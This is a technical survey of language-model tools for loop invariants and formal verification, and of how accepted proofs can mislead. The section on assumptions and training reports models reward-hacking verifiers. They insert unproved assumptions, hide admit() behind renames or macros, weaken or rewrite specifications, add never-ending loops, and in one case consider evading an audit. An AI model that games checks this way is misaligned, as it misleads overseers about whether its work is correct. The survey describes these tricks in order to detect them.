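Lemur's rule for stable conditions would suit this program because `flag` never changes during a run. The proof that assumes `flag` needs only `k == 0`, and the one that assumes `!flag` needs only `j == 2*k+2`, so neither needs an "or".

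### A branch that can never run

The other program starts with all four variables at 0:

```
while (unknown()) {
    if (unknown())      { x = x + 1; y = y + 100; }
    else if (unknown()) { if (x >= 4) { x = x + 1; y = y + 1; } }
    else if (y > 10*w)  { if (z >= 100*x) y = -y; }
    w = w + 1;
    z = z + 10;
}
assert(x < 4 || y > 2);
```

The danger is `y = -y`. If it could run when `x` is 4 and `y` is 400, the assertion would be false. The proof shows that it never runs, using two clauses, `y <= 100*x` and `z == 10*w`:

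1. Both clauses are true at the start, when every variable is 0.
2. The first branch adds 100 to `y` and to `100*x`. The second adds only 1 to `y` while adding 100 to `100*x`. Every pass adds 10 to `z` and to `10*w`. Neither branch can therefore break either clause.
3. To reach `y = -y`, a pass needs `y > 10*w` and `z >= 100*x`. Since `z` equals `10*w`, this gives `y > z >= 100*x >= y`. No number is greater than itself, so the pass cannot get there.

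With the negation ruled out, `y >= x` is also an invariant. If `x` is at least 4, then so is `y`, and the assertion holds.

GPT-4.1 instead proposed clauses that allowed for a negative `y`, but the negation did not preserve them. After feedback, the model tried to fix how the clauses handled negative values, even though `y` is never negative. LORIS looks for a faulty step in a proof, but the mistake here was an assumption about the program that the proof started from.

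Studying the third branch separately wouldn't help either. Taken alone, its two conditions can both hold, for example when `y = 5` and the other variables are 0. They contradict each other only when combined with the relations that the rest of the loop maintains. Any method that divides a loop by its branches faces this problem, because the information needed for one branch may come from the others.

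### One path at a time

Dividing the loop is nevertheless an obvious remedy for the flag program, where each branch is easy to understand separately. Wang, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *BALI*, propose a method that works as follows:

1. **Build the control-flow graph.** A parser turns the C source into a diagram in which each node is a piece of code and each arrow leads to code that can run next. An `if` has two outgoing arrows.
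2. **List the paths.** The algorithm follows the graph from its entry. At an `if` it explores both branches, and at a loop it lists the paths through the body.
3. **Get and check clauses for each path.** The model receives one path at a time, beginning with the innermost loops and the earliest branches. An SMT solver checks the clauses it returns. Those that pass become a summary of the path and go into later prompts.
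4. **Join the branches.** The summary of an `if` is the summary of its true branch "or" the summary of its false branch.
5. **Ask about the whole loop.** The model receives the summaries and the complete source code, and proposes invariants for the program.
6. **Check again.** The solver tests these invariants. If they fail, the model gets a counterexample and tries again until it succeeds or time runs out.

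For the flag program, step 3 could produce `flag && k == 0` for one path and `!flag && j == 2*k+2` for the other. Step 4 would then join them into the invariant that LORIS failed to find.

BALI's joining step also limits the growth in the number of cases. It summarises each `if` separately, so ten successive `if` statements need 20 branch summaries instead of 1,024 path summaries. However, separate summaries can lose the connection between branches. Suppose two successive `if` statements both test `flag`, and the first sets `p` to 1 or 2 and the second sets `q` to the same value. Joining the results gives `(p == 1 || p == 2) && (q == 1 || q == 2)`, which allows `p = 1` with `q = 2`, although no run produces that pair. To exclude it, either the summaries must keep the condition on `flag` or the model must recover the connection in step 5.

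Wang and colleagues report preliminary success with BALI on SV-COMP programs that Clause2Inv and LaM4Inv had failed on. They give no figures, not even the number of programs, and they leave full automation to future work. BALI's design is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that it works.

### Why the last check is indispensable

The program with `a`, `j` and `m` shows why the summaries that BALI collects need a second check, even though a solver has already accepted them.

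Consider only the path that adds 1 to `a`. The clause `a == j-1` is true at the start, where `a` is 0 and `j` is 1, and this path preserves it because both sides grow by 1. For the path that subtracts 1, `a == -(j-1)` works in the same way. Each clause is correct for its own path. Joined with "or", they fail as soon as a run takes both:

| Moment | `j` | `a` | `a == j-1` | `a == -(j-1)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
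| Before the loop | 1 | 0 | true | true |
| After a step up | 2 | 1 | true | false |
| After a step down | 3 | 0 | false | false |

A tool that relied on the joined summary could accept a false assertion. For `m = 2`, the summary implies that `a` ends at 2 or -2, so the tool would accept `a != 0`, although two of the four possible runs end at 0. The whole-loop check requires every path to preserve the complete invariant, so it rejects the summary. The correct invariant, `-(j-1) <= a <= j-1`, covers the two extremes and the values between them, which are not apparent from either path alone.

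The "or" worked in the flag program because each run takes the same branch on every pass. If later passes can take another branch, a fact about one path must also remain true after the other branches run.

*Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) describes a method that groups runs by the set of program locations they visit, regardless of order or repetition. The program with `a`, `j` and `m` has three groups: runs that only go up, runs that only go down, and runs that do both. Because a program has finitely many locations, it has finitely many groups, so the analysis ends even if the loop has no bound. However, the third group contains runs of every length, so the model must still work out the range of `a`.

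### Loops that change phase

Some loops take one branch for a while and then switch permanently to another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, a follow-up to BALI from November 2026, use an example that simplifies to this:

```
x = 0;
w = 0;
while (unknown()) {
    if (x < z) w = w + 1;
    else       w = w - 2;
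    x = x + 1;
}
if (x > y + z) assert(w <= 0);
```

The variables `y` and `z` can have any values as long as `y > z`. Since `x` only grows and `z` never changes, the loop cannot return to the first branch once `x` has reached `z`. It therefore behaves like two simpler loops, one after the other.

If `z` is positive, `w` and `x` both grow by 1 in the first phase, so `w == x`. The second phase begins with `w` equal to `z`, and each pass subtracts 2 from `w`, which gives `w == z - 2*(x-z)`, or `w == 3*z - 2*x`. If `z` is 0 or negative, the loop skips the first phase, and `w == -2*x`. Splitting a loop into phases predates language models, and tools such as ImplCheck search for multiphase invariants without using one.

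Combining the phases is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues' hand-derived invariant describes the first phase as `x < z`, `z > 0` and `w >= 0`. This is true but not inductive. The state `x = 2`, `z = 3`, `w = 5`, `y = 4` satisfies it, and one pass leads to `x = 3` and `w = 6`, but the second phase then requires `w` to be 3. The first phase needs the exact relation `w == x`, because the second phase starts from whatever value the first leaves.

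Their tool, CLOVER, found that relation. It lists the possible combinations of the guard and the branch conditions, including the case where the loop exits, and prompts the model separately for several candidates for each combination. It then takes one candidate for each combination, joins them with "or" and sends the result to the solver. PAL2Inv, an earlier tool that also works with paths, prompts the model once for clauses about every path.

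CLOVER's main addition is the repair step. In one attempt, its candidates were:

- For the exit, `x >= z && w <= 0`.
- For `x < z`, `y > z && x <= z && w == x`.
- For `x >= z`, `x >= z && y > z && w == -2*(x-z)`.

The third candidate would be right if `w` were 0 at the switch. The solver returned the counterexample `y = 4`, `z = 3`, `x = 3`, `w = 3`. One pass through the loop from there leads to `x = 4` and `w = 1`, a state that none of the three candidates allows. Since the counterexample has `x >= z`, CLOVER revised only the third candidate. After four rounds, that candidate had become `w == 3*z - 2*x` with an upper bound on `x`, and the joined invariant passed.

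This kind of repair works only if the variables' values show which branch a pass will take. In the program with `a`, `j` and `m`, they don't, because the branch depends on `unknown()`. Even in programs where the values do identify the branch, the faulty clause may belong to another phase that passed on the wrong value.

CLOVER solved 35 of 54 multiphase programs. The best earlier tool built on a language model solved 29, and the best traditional tool solved 22. The improvement is moderate, and CLOVER left 19 programs unsolved even though it was designed for programs of this kind.

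### Combining a model with symbolic execution

Symbolic execution offers a different way to divide the work. It runs a program on symbols such as "the initial value of `y`" and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. It precisely describes code without loops, but it would run forever on a loop with no fixed bound, so it needs an invariant to get past the loop.

ARSPG, the tool that Yang and colleagues built, first runs the loop body symbolically to see what happens to each variable. It then writes part of the invariant itself:

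- If the body never changes a variable, ARSPG adds a clause that the variable keeps its initial value.
- If the program skips the loop, all variables keep their initial values, and ARSPG adds this too.
- For a variable that the body does change, ARSPG leaves a blank for the model to fill.

Each clause has the form "if the program reached the loop by this path, then this fact holds". An `if` before the loop therefore produces separate cases automatically. The templates don't separate the cases for an `if` inside the loop, so the model must still find a formula that covers all the branches.

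Yang and colleagues tested the parts of ARSPG on 80 selected programs. On the first attempt, the model alone solved 15, and adding symbolic execution and templates raised this to 26. The full tool, which also repairs invariants using the verifier's errors, solved all 80. The perfect score suggests that the selection favoured ARSPG, since with GPT-4o it solved only 87% of a standard set of simple loops on the first attempt. The increase from 15 to 26 is better evidence that symbolic execution helps, and most of the remaining improvement came from repair.

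For programs with pointers, symbolic execution can also provide the data for guessing an invariant. LLM-SE, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, runs the loop body several times and records a description of memory after each pass. For a loop that reverses a linked list, these descriptions show one reversed element, then two, then three. A small model trained to recognise such patterns replaces the growing chain with a general statement that a list segment runs from one pointer to another. The resulting invariant has an "or" even though the loop has no `if`, because the starting state doesn't fit the general pattern.

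On the first attempt, LLM-SE solved 38.8% of 312 programs with lists, trees and hash tables, and GPT-4 solved 12.5%. Symbolic execution with an untrained version of the same small model solved only 8.3%, so the tool needed both the symbolic descriptions and a model trained to use them.

In *Enhancing Automated Loop Invariant Generation for Complex Programs with Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) present ACInv, which uses static analysis to extract a program's data structures, its loops and the variables that each loop changes. A language model first writes definitions for the data structures, then invariants for each loop, starting with the innermost. Another model call judges whether each invariant is correct, and a further call strengthens those judged correct and weakens or discards the rest. These judgements can be wrong, so a verifier must still check the invariants.

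ACInv solved 21% more programs than AutoSpec, an earlier tool that asks for a specification of each program component in turn. The advantage came from programs with data structures, and the two tools performed similarly on purely numerical programs. ACInv doesn't separate the branches within a loop, so its results support dividing up complicated programs in general but provide little evidence about whether separating branches helps.

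### Is branching the real cause of failure?

Results broken down by control flow are mixed. *SpecGen* (2024) has the clearest figures, for 120 Java programs that average 21 lines. The model must write a full specification, including preconditions and postconditions as well as loop invariants. A program counts as solved if the verifier accepts the specification, even if it is weak.

| Type of program | Programs | GPT-3.5 with four examples | AutoSpec | SpecGen |
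|---|---|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 26 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Branches, no loops | 23 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Loop without branches | 24 | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Loop with branches | 26 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Nested loops | 21 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

GPT-3.5 alone had more trouble with loops than with branches. It solved 87% of the programs with branches but no loops, and fewer than half of those with a single loop. Branches inside the loop made little difference, as it solved 46% of the single-loop programs with them and 42% of those without.

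The two more elaborate tools, AutoSpec and SpecGen, show a different pattern. Both solved over 90% of the loops without branches, but on loops with branches AutoSpec solved 62% and SpecGen 77%. The difficulty of branching probably shows only when a tool can already handle ordinary loops.

*AutoReSpec* (2026), a newer tool, has nearly closed that gap. It reports verified specifications for 25 of 26 loops with branches, 18 of 19 without, and 15 of 17 nested loops. On programs this small, a branch in the loop no longer makes it much harder to get *some* specification accepted.

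Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, tested models on FormalBench, a larger set of 700 Java programs. The models succeeded mainly on programs without loops, whether or not they branched, and on fewer than 10% of programs with loops. This again suggests that loops were the main difficulty, but notation also caused many failures. The most common type of error was invalid syntax, and models often used operators for sums and products that the verifier could not reason about.

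Even the way a program is written can affect whether a model succeeds. Le-Cong and colleagues rewrote programs without changing their meaning, such as by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or an `else if` into a nested `if`. When a model had succeeded on the original, it failed on 27% to 39% of the rewritten versions. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because a model's answers vary between runs and it would sometimes fail on an unchanged program too.

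If the number of paths is the main difficulty, splitting by path should help most on programs with many paths. *Path2Spec* (2026) gives some support for this. With its repair loop switched off, the tool solved 50% of 385 programs, compared with 52% for SpecGen, and did better than SpecGen only on the more complex programs, such as those with many paths or deeper nesting. This evidence is indirect, because Path2Spec doesn't generate loop invariants itself.

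Data structures have a larger and more consistent effect than branches. In Liu and colleagues' LLM-SE study, GPT-4 solved 34% of the programs with singly linked lists and 14% of those with doubly linked lists in eight attempts. Short numerical programs are far easier. LORIS failed on only a few of them, two of which had branches.

Programs with several loops are also harder. On the first attempt with GPT-4o, ARSPG's accuracy fell from 87% on single loops to 61% and 52% on two sets with multiple and nested loops. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to nesting, which makes it hard to determine through symbolic execution what is true when an inner loop begins. They also note that many of the programs lack explicit loop conditions.

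CLOVER solved 97% of 366 standard numerical programs but only 65% of multiphase programs, which is the best evidence that branching itself matters. However, the two groups come from different collections and may differ in other ways. Every comparison here has the same problem, because programs with branches in their loops may also be longer or use more arrays, and none of these studies varies the branches while holding the rest constant. One could test the effect of branching by rewriting a multiphase loop as two loops that compute the same result and giving both versions to the same model.

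## What an accepted proof can still hide

A false candidate cannot get a false target accepted if the verifier is sound and the file it reads faithfully describes the program. Quokka protects this guarantee by taking only a single condition from the model and inserting it into the program. Many newer tools let the model rewrite a whole file in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or in Rust with annotations for the verifier Verus. The model can then turn a failed proof into a success without proving anything. Even without tampering, some proofs don't cover the program that people run.

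### Assumptions in place of proofs

Dafny and Verus let programmers state a fact without proving it. In Verus, `assume(P)` adds the fact `P` at one point in the code, and `admit()` accepts whatever remains to be proved there. The marker `external_body` makes Verus trust a function's postcondition without checking the function's body. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) explains that these constructs exist to state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment. For instance, a program that reads a temperature sensor has to assume something about the readings, because they don't come from code that can be verified. Programmers also use assumptions as placeholders while they work on a long proof.

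An assumption left in a finished proof can hide a mistake. Here is the program with `a`, `j` and `m` again, with a bug in the downward step:

```
a = 0;
j = 1;
while (j <= m) {
    if (unknown()) a = a + 1;
    else           a = a - 2;
    j = j + 1;
}
assume(-m <= a && a <= m);
assert(-m <= a && a <= m);
```

For `m = 3`, `a` can end at -6. The verifier still accepts the assertion because the assumption discards every run that would violate it. The proof needs no invariant and would succeed with any loop body. Replacing the assumption with `assume(false)` would make any assertion pass.

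Language models do write such proofs. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a pipeline that produced 6.9 million verified Rust programs as training data. In one of its examples, a function checks whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The model wrote no loop invariant and assumed the postcondition after the loop. The code happened to be correct, but the verifier would also have accepted the proof if the function had returned the wrong answer.

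A verifier's summary may not show that a proof rests on unproved assumptions. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each item points to both its neighbours. The verifier reported "45 verified, 0 errors" with 11 unproved assumptions still in the file, down from 75 earlier. All 11 concern the link between following the pointers and an item's position in the abstract list. The paper reports the number openly, but anyone who read only the summary line would think the proof was complete.

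### What happens in training

Training a model on a verifier's verdict can make the problem worse, because it rewards anything the verifier accepts. The VeruSyn paper reports that smaller models are especially prone to cheating, and that a model cheats more and more if nobody filters the cheating proofs out of its training data.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* measured how often this happens. Its training system audits every submission for altered specifications and unproved assumptions. On Dafny programs, 10% to 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on model size. The paper attributes these failures mainly to models rewriting a specification they were told not to change.

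The audit's result outranks the verifier's in the score:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but with an altered specification | -1 to 0 |
| No submission | -1.5 |
| Contains an unproved assumption | -2 or less |

By the end of training, the largest model's audit failures had fallen to near zero on Dafny, and to 0.4% of submissions when it wrote code and proofs for a benchmark of Python programs. The penalties evidently discourage cheats that the audit can detect. But these figures come from the same audit, so any cheat it missed would be counted as an honest success.

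In one episode, the model had a specification that no program could satisfy. It worked this out and filled the gap in the proof with an unproved assumption, and the verifier accepted every condition. After the audit penalised the submission, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

### Keeping assumptions out

Searching the file for the word `assume` isn't enough. Strelbytska and colleagues list Verus examples that such a search would miss or misread. A file can import `admit` under another name, such as `shh`, and then call `shh()`. It can put `assume(false)` inside a macro called `m`, so that only `m!()` appears in the proof itself. It can also declare a function whose postcondition is `false`, mark it `external_body`, and call it wherever a proof is difficult, because the verifier can derive anything from `false`.

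Banning all assumptions and trusted-function markers would also reject legitimate programs, since the original file may contain assumptions that its author needs. The usual solution is to compare the file before and after the model edits it and reject any new assumption or trusted-function marker. VeruSyn, TLA-Verus and the training system above all do this.

Their checks still depend on a list of forbidden constructs, which can be incomplete. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* acknowledges that its proof check is only as strong as the list for the language in use. If a new version of Verus added another way to skip a proof, the check would miss it until someone updated the list.

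The safer approach is to list what the model is allowed to add and reject everything else. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) comes close to this. It uses Dafny's own parser to remove added annotations, such as invariants and assertions, and requires the rest to be identical to the original program. If the parser removes only harmless kinds of annotation, anything else the model added will remain and the comparison will fail, even if nobody anticipated the trick.

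*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) applies the idea to Lean, a proof assistant. VeriPy translates Python programs so that Dafny or Lean can verify them, and people or language models can supply extra proof files. It checks that the Lean files contain only permitted kinds of declaration, and it audits the axioms behind each theorem they export. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, so the audit finds an axiom even if it has been renamed or hidden in a macro.

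Giving the model less to write is simpler still. When Strelbytska and colleagues compared eleven models, each model returned only the body of one proof. The test program inserted it into the original file, so the model could not change the problem around it. The body could still contain `admit()`, so they also checked for assumptions. A tool that accepts only a formula for a loop invariant leaves even less room for such workarounds.

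An agent that can run commands might edit the checker or approve its own work, so its access also needs to be restricted. The TLA-Verus pipeline runs the agent that writes proofs, the agent that reviews them and the scripts that accept them under three separate user accounts. The scripts record each decision in a signed log that the proof-writing agent can read but not change.

### A different program or a weaker specification

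The model can also give a valid proof of a program it has changed. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, the model changed the initialization of a sorting-style loop from `b := a+1` to `b := a` and added the invariant `a <= b <= n`. The invariant now requires only `a <= n` before the loop, instead of the `a+1 <= n` that the original line would need. The changed loop starts one element earlier than the one the programmer wrote.

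They add that the checks in DafnyBench, a widely used collection of Dafny programs, miss some changes of this kind, and that cheating inflated earlier scores, though they don't say by how much.

In VeruSyn's data, the most common form of cheating was changing the specification. In one case the model deleted the word `ensures`, which introduces the postconditions in Verus, so they became part of the `requires` list of preconditions above them. The function no longer had to establish anything, so its proof was trivial. Its callers instead had to prove, before calling it, the conditions it was meant to guarantee.

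Comparing specifications catches this more reliably than searching for assumptions, because the correct specification is known in advance. VeruSyn computes a fingerprint of each function's specification and rejects the program if any fingerprint has changed. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* compares the parsed content of each clause, so a model may change the spacing or reorder independent clauses. The model may also add assertions inside a function, since the verifier has to prove them, but it may not add a precondition, because that would exclude inputs the original function had to handle.

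### Specifications that were weak from the start

No comparison helps if the original specification is too weak. *SpecRL* (2026) illustrates Dafny with a method that finds the largest number in an array. The postcondition shown there requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. This is true of the maximum, but it is also true of many other numbers. The following method satisfies it by adding up the whole array:

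```
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
{
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length && m >= 0
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= a[k]
  {
    m := m + a[i];
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The type `nat` allows no negative numbers, so adding an element never makes `m` smaller, and the new total is at least as large as the element just added. The invariant therefore meets all three conditions. For an array containing 3, 5 and 2, the method returns 10. The missing postcondition is that `m` equals one of the elements:

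`exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]`

With this added, Dafny would reject the summing version.

Ordinary test cases can expose a weak specification if the verifier checks them against the specification alone. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), each Dafny method comes with test cases. When Dafny verifies a test, it uses only the method's preconditions and postconditions, not its body. Suppose a test calls `Max` on 3, 5 and 2 and asserts that the result is 5. Dafny can't prove the assertion, because the weak postcondition also allows 10. The test would fail even if the body computed the maximum correctly, so the failure points to the specification. But sometimes the specification is strong enough and Dafny only needs a hint to complete the proof, so a person still has to look at the failure.

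SpecRL uses tests during training to reward a model for writing more complete specifications. This is useful when the model writes the specification it has to prove, because it can then write one that is easy to prove.

Weak specifications also spoil training data. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write verified Dafny programs, and its outputs quickly became short and repetitive. Some postconditions hardly restricted the result, and in other cases the file contained helper functions that already gave the answer, which the model learned to call. The paper stresses that the verifier was right about every program it accepted and that the fault lay in the specifications.

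*ExVerus* (2026) found many tasks in a synthetic Verus dataset whose preconditions and postconditions made the programs trivial to verify. To filter them out, it had a language model judge each task five times with slightly different prompts and took a majority vote, which left 67 tasks. Such filtering helps clean up a dataset, but a majority vote from one model is weak evidence that any particular specification is right.

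### Theorems about nothing

A specification can look strong and still be empty because the system it describes never does anything. Strelbytska and colleagues found an example while translating descriptions of distributed systems into Verus. The original was a protocol for choosing a leader among several computers, and the property to prove was that no two computers lead in the same term.

The model first generated a ten-step run ending with two leaders as evidence that the property was false. A second model, used as a reviewer, retraced the run and found that the first step was impossible. The protocol's description required one variable to have two different values at once, so with three or more computers the system could never leave its initial state. The first model then proved the property, which holds because, with two or more computers, none ever becomes even a candidate for leader.

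The theorem is true and the proof is correct, but the result is useless as evidence that the real protocol is safe. Checking a second property, that some computer eventually becomes leader, would have exposed the problem, because the faulty description violates it. In general, it helps to prove that a program can do something useful as well as that it never does anything bad.

Two quick tests can find many empty proofs. One is to run the verifier with the proof removed. If verification still succeeds, the claim is either very easy or vacuous. Strelbytska and colleagues discarded about 2% of the translations made by fixed rules for this reason, and 9% of those that a language model had made and judged provable.

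The other test is to insert `assert(false)` and run the verifier again. If the verifier proves the assertion, no run covered by the proof reaches that point. This exposes `assume(false)`, contradictory preconditions and loops that never end, though the assertion also passes in legitimately unreachable code. The test misses the assumption in the buggy program above, because some runs finish with `a` between `-m` and `m`.

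### When the integers run out

A proof about unlimited integers can fail on a machine with 32-bit integers, as the loop that adds 7 showed. The original program with `a`, `j` and `m` has the same problem, although its proof looked complete in the first section.

Suppose all three variables are signed 32-bit integers. The largest possible value is then 2,147,483,647. If `m` has exactly this value, the last pass should begin with `j` equal to `m` and finish with `j` equal to `m+1`. But `m+1` doesn't fit in 32 bits. The C standard leaves the result undefined, so a compiler may do anything with such a program. On typical hardware the number wraps around to the smallest possible value:

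| Moment | Unlimited integers | 32-bit integers with wraparound |
|---|---|---|
| `j` at the start of the pass | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 |
| `j` after the pass | 2,147,483,648 | -2,147,483,648 |
| `j <= m` | false, so the loop ends | true, so the loop continues |

No 32-bit integer is larger than `m`, so the guard never becomes false and the loop runs forever. The clause `1 <= j` in the invariant is also now false. Of more than two billion positive values of `m`, only this one causes the failure, so a tester would be unlikely to find it by accident.

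A stronger precondition, `m < 2147483647`, fixes this. With it, the invariant's clause `j <= m+1` keeps `j` at or below 2,147,483,647, and its bounds on `a` keep `a` between `-m` and `m`. Every value then fits in 32 bits, so the proof about unlimited integers also applies to the machine. Callers must now satisfy the precondition, and a caller outside the verified code may not. VeriPy can generate guards that check such conditions when the program runs.

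A verifier can handle machine integers in two ways. It can represent each variable as a string of bits and reproduce the machine's arithmetic exactly, which often makes the proof slower. Or it can treat the variables as ordinary whole numbers and prove separately that every result stays in range. Dafny's basic integer type needs no range proof, because the compiled program also uses integers of unlimited size.

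Published results often leave this check out. VerIbmc's best total of 431 solved programs includes 14 that it could prove only with unlimited integers, which leaves 417 proved with machine integers. Pirzada and colleagues included the 14 for a fair comparison, because all the competing tools assume unlimited integers. ESBMC can reproduce machine arithmetic exactly, so VerIbmc users can choose this stricter setting, and should do so if they want to rely on a proof for real C code.

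### Loops that never end

Since the Hoare rule doesn't require the loop to end, it is easy to prove something absurd about one that never does:

```
while (true) { }
assert(0 == 1);
```

Suppose a loop's guard is `true` and the proposed invariant is also `true`. The invariant holds before the loop, and every pass preserves it. Sufficiency requires the invariant and the negated guard together to imply the assertion after the loop. The negated guard is `false`, which implies everything, so this third condition also holds. The result is technically correct because no run ever reaches the assertion.

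Models have used this as a shortcut. In another VeruSyn example, a function should return the largest number seen so far at each position in a list. The model wrote the code without any invariant, then added `loop { assert(true); }` just before the function returned. Nothing after that loop can run, so Verus accepted the postcondition. The code above the loop looks reasonable, but the function never returns. Verus has since started requiring a `decreases` clause on loops, which states a quantity that gets smaller with each pass.

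A termination proof closes this gap by showing that the program reaches the postcondition. For the program with `a`, `j` and `m`, it uses the decreasing quantity `m+1-j` from the first section, which the clause `j <= m+1` keeps from falling below zero. Requiring the proof also guards against the overflow above. When `j` wraps around from the largest integer to the smallest, `m+1-j` increases, so a verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the proof.

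Finding the decreasing quantity takes guesswork, as finding an invariant does, and language models can help with both. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* presents LIFT, in which a model proposes an upper limit on the number of passes and a sound checker accepts or rejects it. In the running example, `j-1` counts the completed passes, so the clause `j <= m+1` already implies a limit of `m`. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 benchmark programs terminate, more than any other tool in the comparison.

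A termination proof shows that a loop ends, but not how soon. A loop that ends after two billion passes can be proved to terminate, though it may be far too slow. Other loops should never end, such as the main loop of a device that reads its sensors until someone switches it off. For these loops, the important properties have to be asserted inside the loop, because the verifier will accept any assertion placed after it.

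### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and contain bugs. Researchers look for them by fuzzing, or running a tool on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing found fifty bugs in Frama-C, which were then fixed. Frama-C also revealed mistakes in Csmith, the program that generated the test inputs. Fuzzing also found soundness bugs in major commercial tools that chip designers use to check that a hardware design matches its C description. Some companies rely on those tools when they approve a design.

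The dangerous bugs in a verifier are those that let a false statement pass. Many bugs are less serious, because a tool that crashes or fails to prove a true statement wastes time but doesn't certify anything false. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026), for example, presents a fuzzer that looks for crashes in the verifier VerCors.

Researchers have found such bugs in some tools but not in others. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) compared six mature analysis tools on tens of thousands of programs and found soundness or precision problems in four of them. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) tested Boogie, a tool that other verifiers use as a back end, and found no incorrect program that Boogie accepted. The paper notes that SMT solvers, including the popular Z3, sometimes have soundness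 bugs. Triggering them takes specially constructed formulas, which random programs are unlikely to produce.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* questions how dangerous these bugs are in practice. The doubt seems reasonable for programs that people write, since a programmer would have to hit a rare bug by accident exactly where the code is wrong. It is less reassuring for a model trained on the verifier's verdict, because if a bug ever lets a false proof through, training rewards the model for using the bug again. The papers discussed here don't report a model exploiting a solver bug, and a model can cheat much more easily through assumptions or weak specifications.

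Proof certificates reduce how much software one has to trust. Some SMT solvers can write out every step of the proof when they find that a formula has no solution. A separate program then checks the steps. This checker doesn't have to search for a proof, so it can be small enough for people to examine closely. However, a certificate covers only the solver's part. If the verifier translated the program into the wrong formula, the solver can still produce a valid certificate for that formula.

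A second verifier can catch some translation errors. An accepted loop invariant is also a kind of certificate, so another tool can check it without repeating the search, which may have taken many calls to a model. This check is more useful when the two tools have little in common. If both use Z3, a bug in Z3 may affect both. ESBMC works with several solvers, including Z3, Boolector and Bitwuzla, so a user can at least repeat the check with a different solver. Two verifiers can still share an error, for example if both treat integers as unbounded, and neither will detect that a specification is too weak.

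### When nobody runs a checker

All these problems arise even though a verifier has accepted the proof. A programmer who asks a chatbot to explain a loop may not use a verifier at all. Pirzada and colleagues point out that a sound verifier would reject a false invariant, but the same invariant could mislead a developer who doesn't check it.

Suppose a developer wants to store the final value of `a` in an array with positions 0 to `m`, and asks whether `j` is a safe position after the loop. A model might wrongly answer that `j <= m` is a loop invariant. The last pass raises `j` to `m+1`, so the program would write one place past the end of the array, a common memory error and sometimes a security hole. The mistake is easy to miss because `j <= m` is true before the loop, the guard tests it, and anyone stepping through the code will see it hold at the start of every pass.

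A verifier would reject the claim, because `j = m` satisfies both the invariant and the guard, and one pass from there leads to `j = m+1`. Without a verifier, the developer can turn the claim into a runtime check after the loop. A single test with any small value of `m` would refute it. Such tests can't prove an invariant, for the reasons Hoare gave, but they take little effort and rule out many false ones. Asking a second model is less reliable, because it may accept the same wrong argument.

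### An audit list

Before relying on an accepted proof, a reviewer can work through these steps:

1. Read the specification, and check that it rejects a few outputs that are clearly wrong.
2. Compare the program and its specification with the originals, allowing only listed kinds of annotation to differ.
3. Find every assumption, axiom and trusted function that remains, and ask for a reason for each.
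4. Insert `assert(false)` at the start of each function and after each loop. If the verifier proves it, find out why.
5. Repeat the proof with the integer sizes of the real machine.
6. Require a termination proof for every loop that is supposed to end.
7. Check the accepted invariants with a second verifier, preferably one that uses a different solver.
8. Treat any invariant that no verifier has accepted as a guess.

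## Measuring how well it works

Papers on these tools usually lead with a success rate, such as 97% of the programs in a test set. That rate may include programs that the verifier can prove without help, or programs that the tool solved in only one run out of five. Two tools can also report similar rates on test sets of very different difficulty.

### What counts as a success

Jansen and colleagues counted the results of one experiment in several ways. They collected up to five answers from ChatGPT for each of 106 C programs and used Frama-C to find the correct invariants. They then gave these to CPAchecker, an automatic verifier, with some of its own loop-handling methods switched off. For comparison, they repeated this step with human-written invariants.

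| What they counted | ChatGPT's invariants | Human invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with a correct invariant | 75 | |
| Programs that CPAchecker proved | 36 | 40 |
| Programs that CPAchecker proved only with the invariant | 15 | 19 |

The same experiment therefore gives ChatGPT a success rate of 71%, 34% or 14%. The lowest figure best measures what the model contributed, and it is only four percentage points below the 18% for human invariants.

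*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* says that ChatGPT's invariants enabled CPAchecker to verify 36 programs in the study, but CPAchecker could verify 21 of those without the invariants.

Later studies use similar measures:

- Verified invariants are candidates that the verifier proved true, whether or not they helped.
- Programs solved include those that the verifier could have solved alone.
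- Programs added are those that the verifier solves with the model's help but not alone in the same time.
- Time saved compares how long the verifier takes with and without the model.
- When a tool runs several times, its makers may count a program if any run succeeds, or report the average share of runs that succeed.

### Scoring against Daikon

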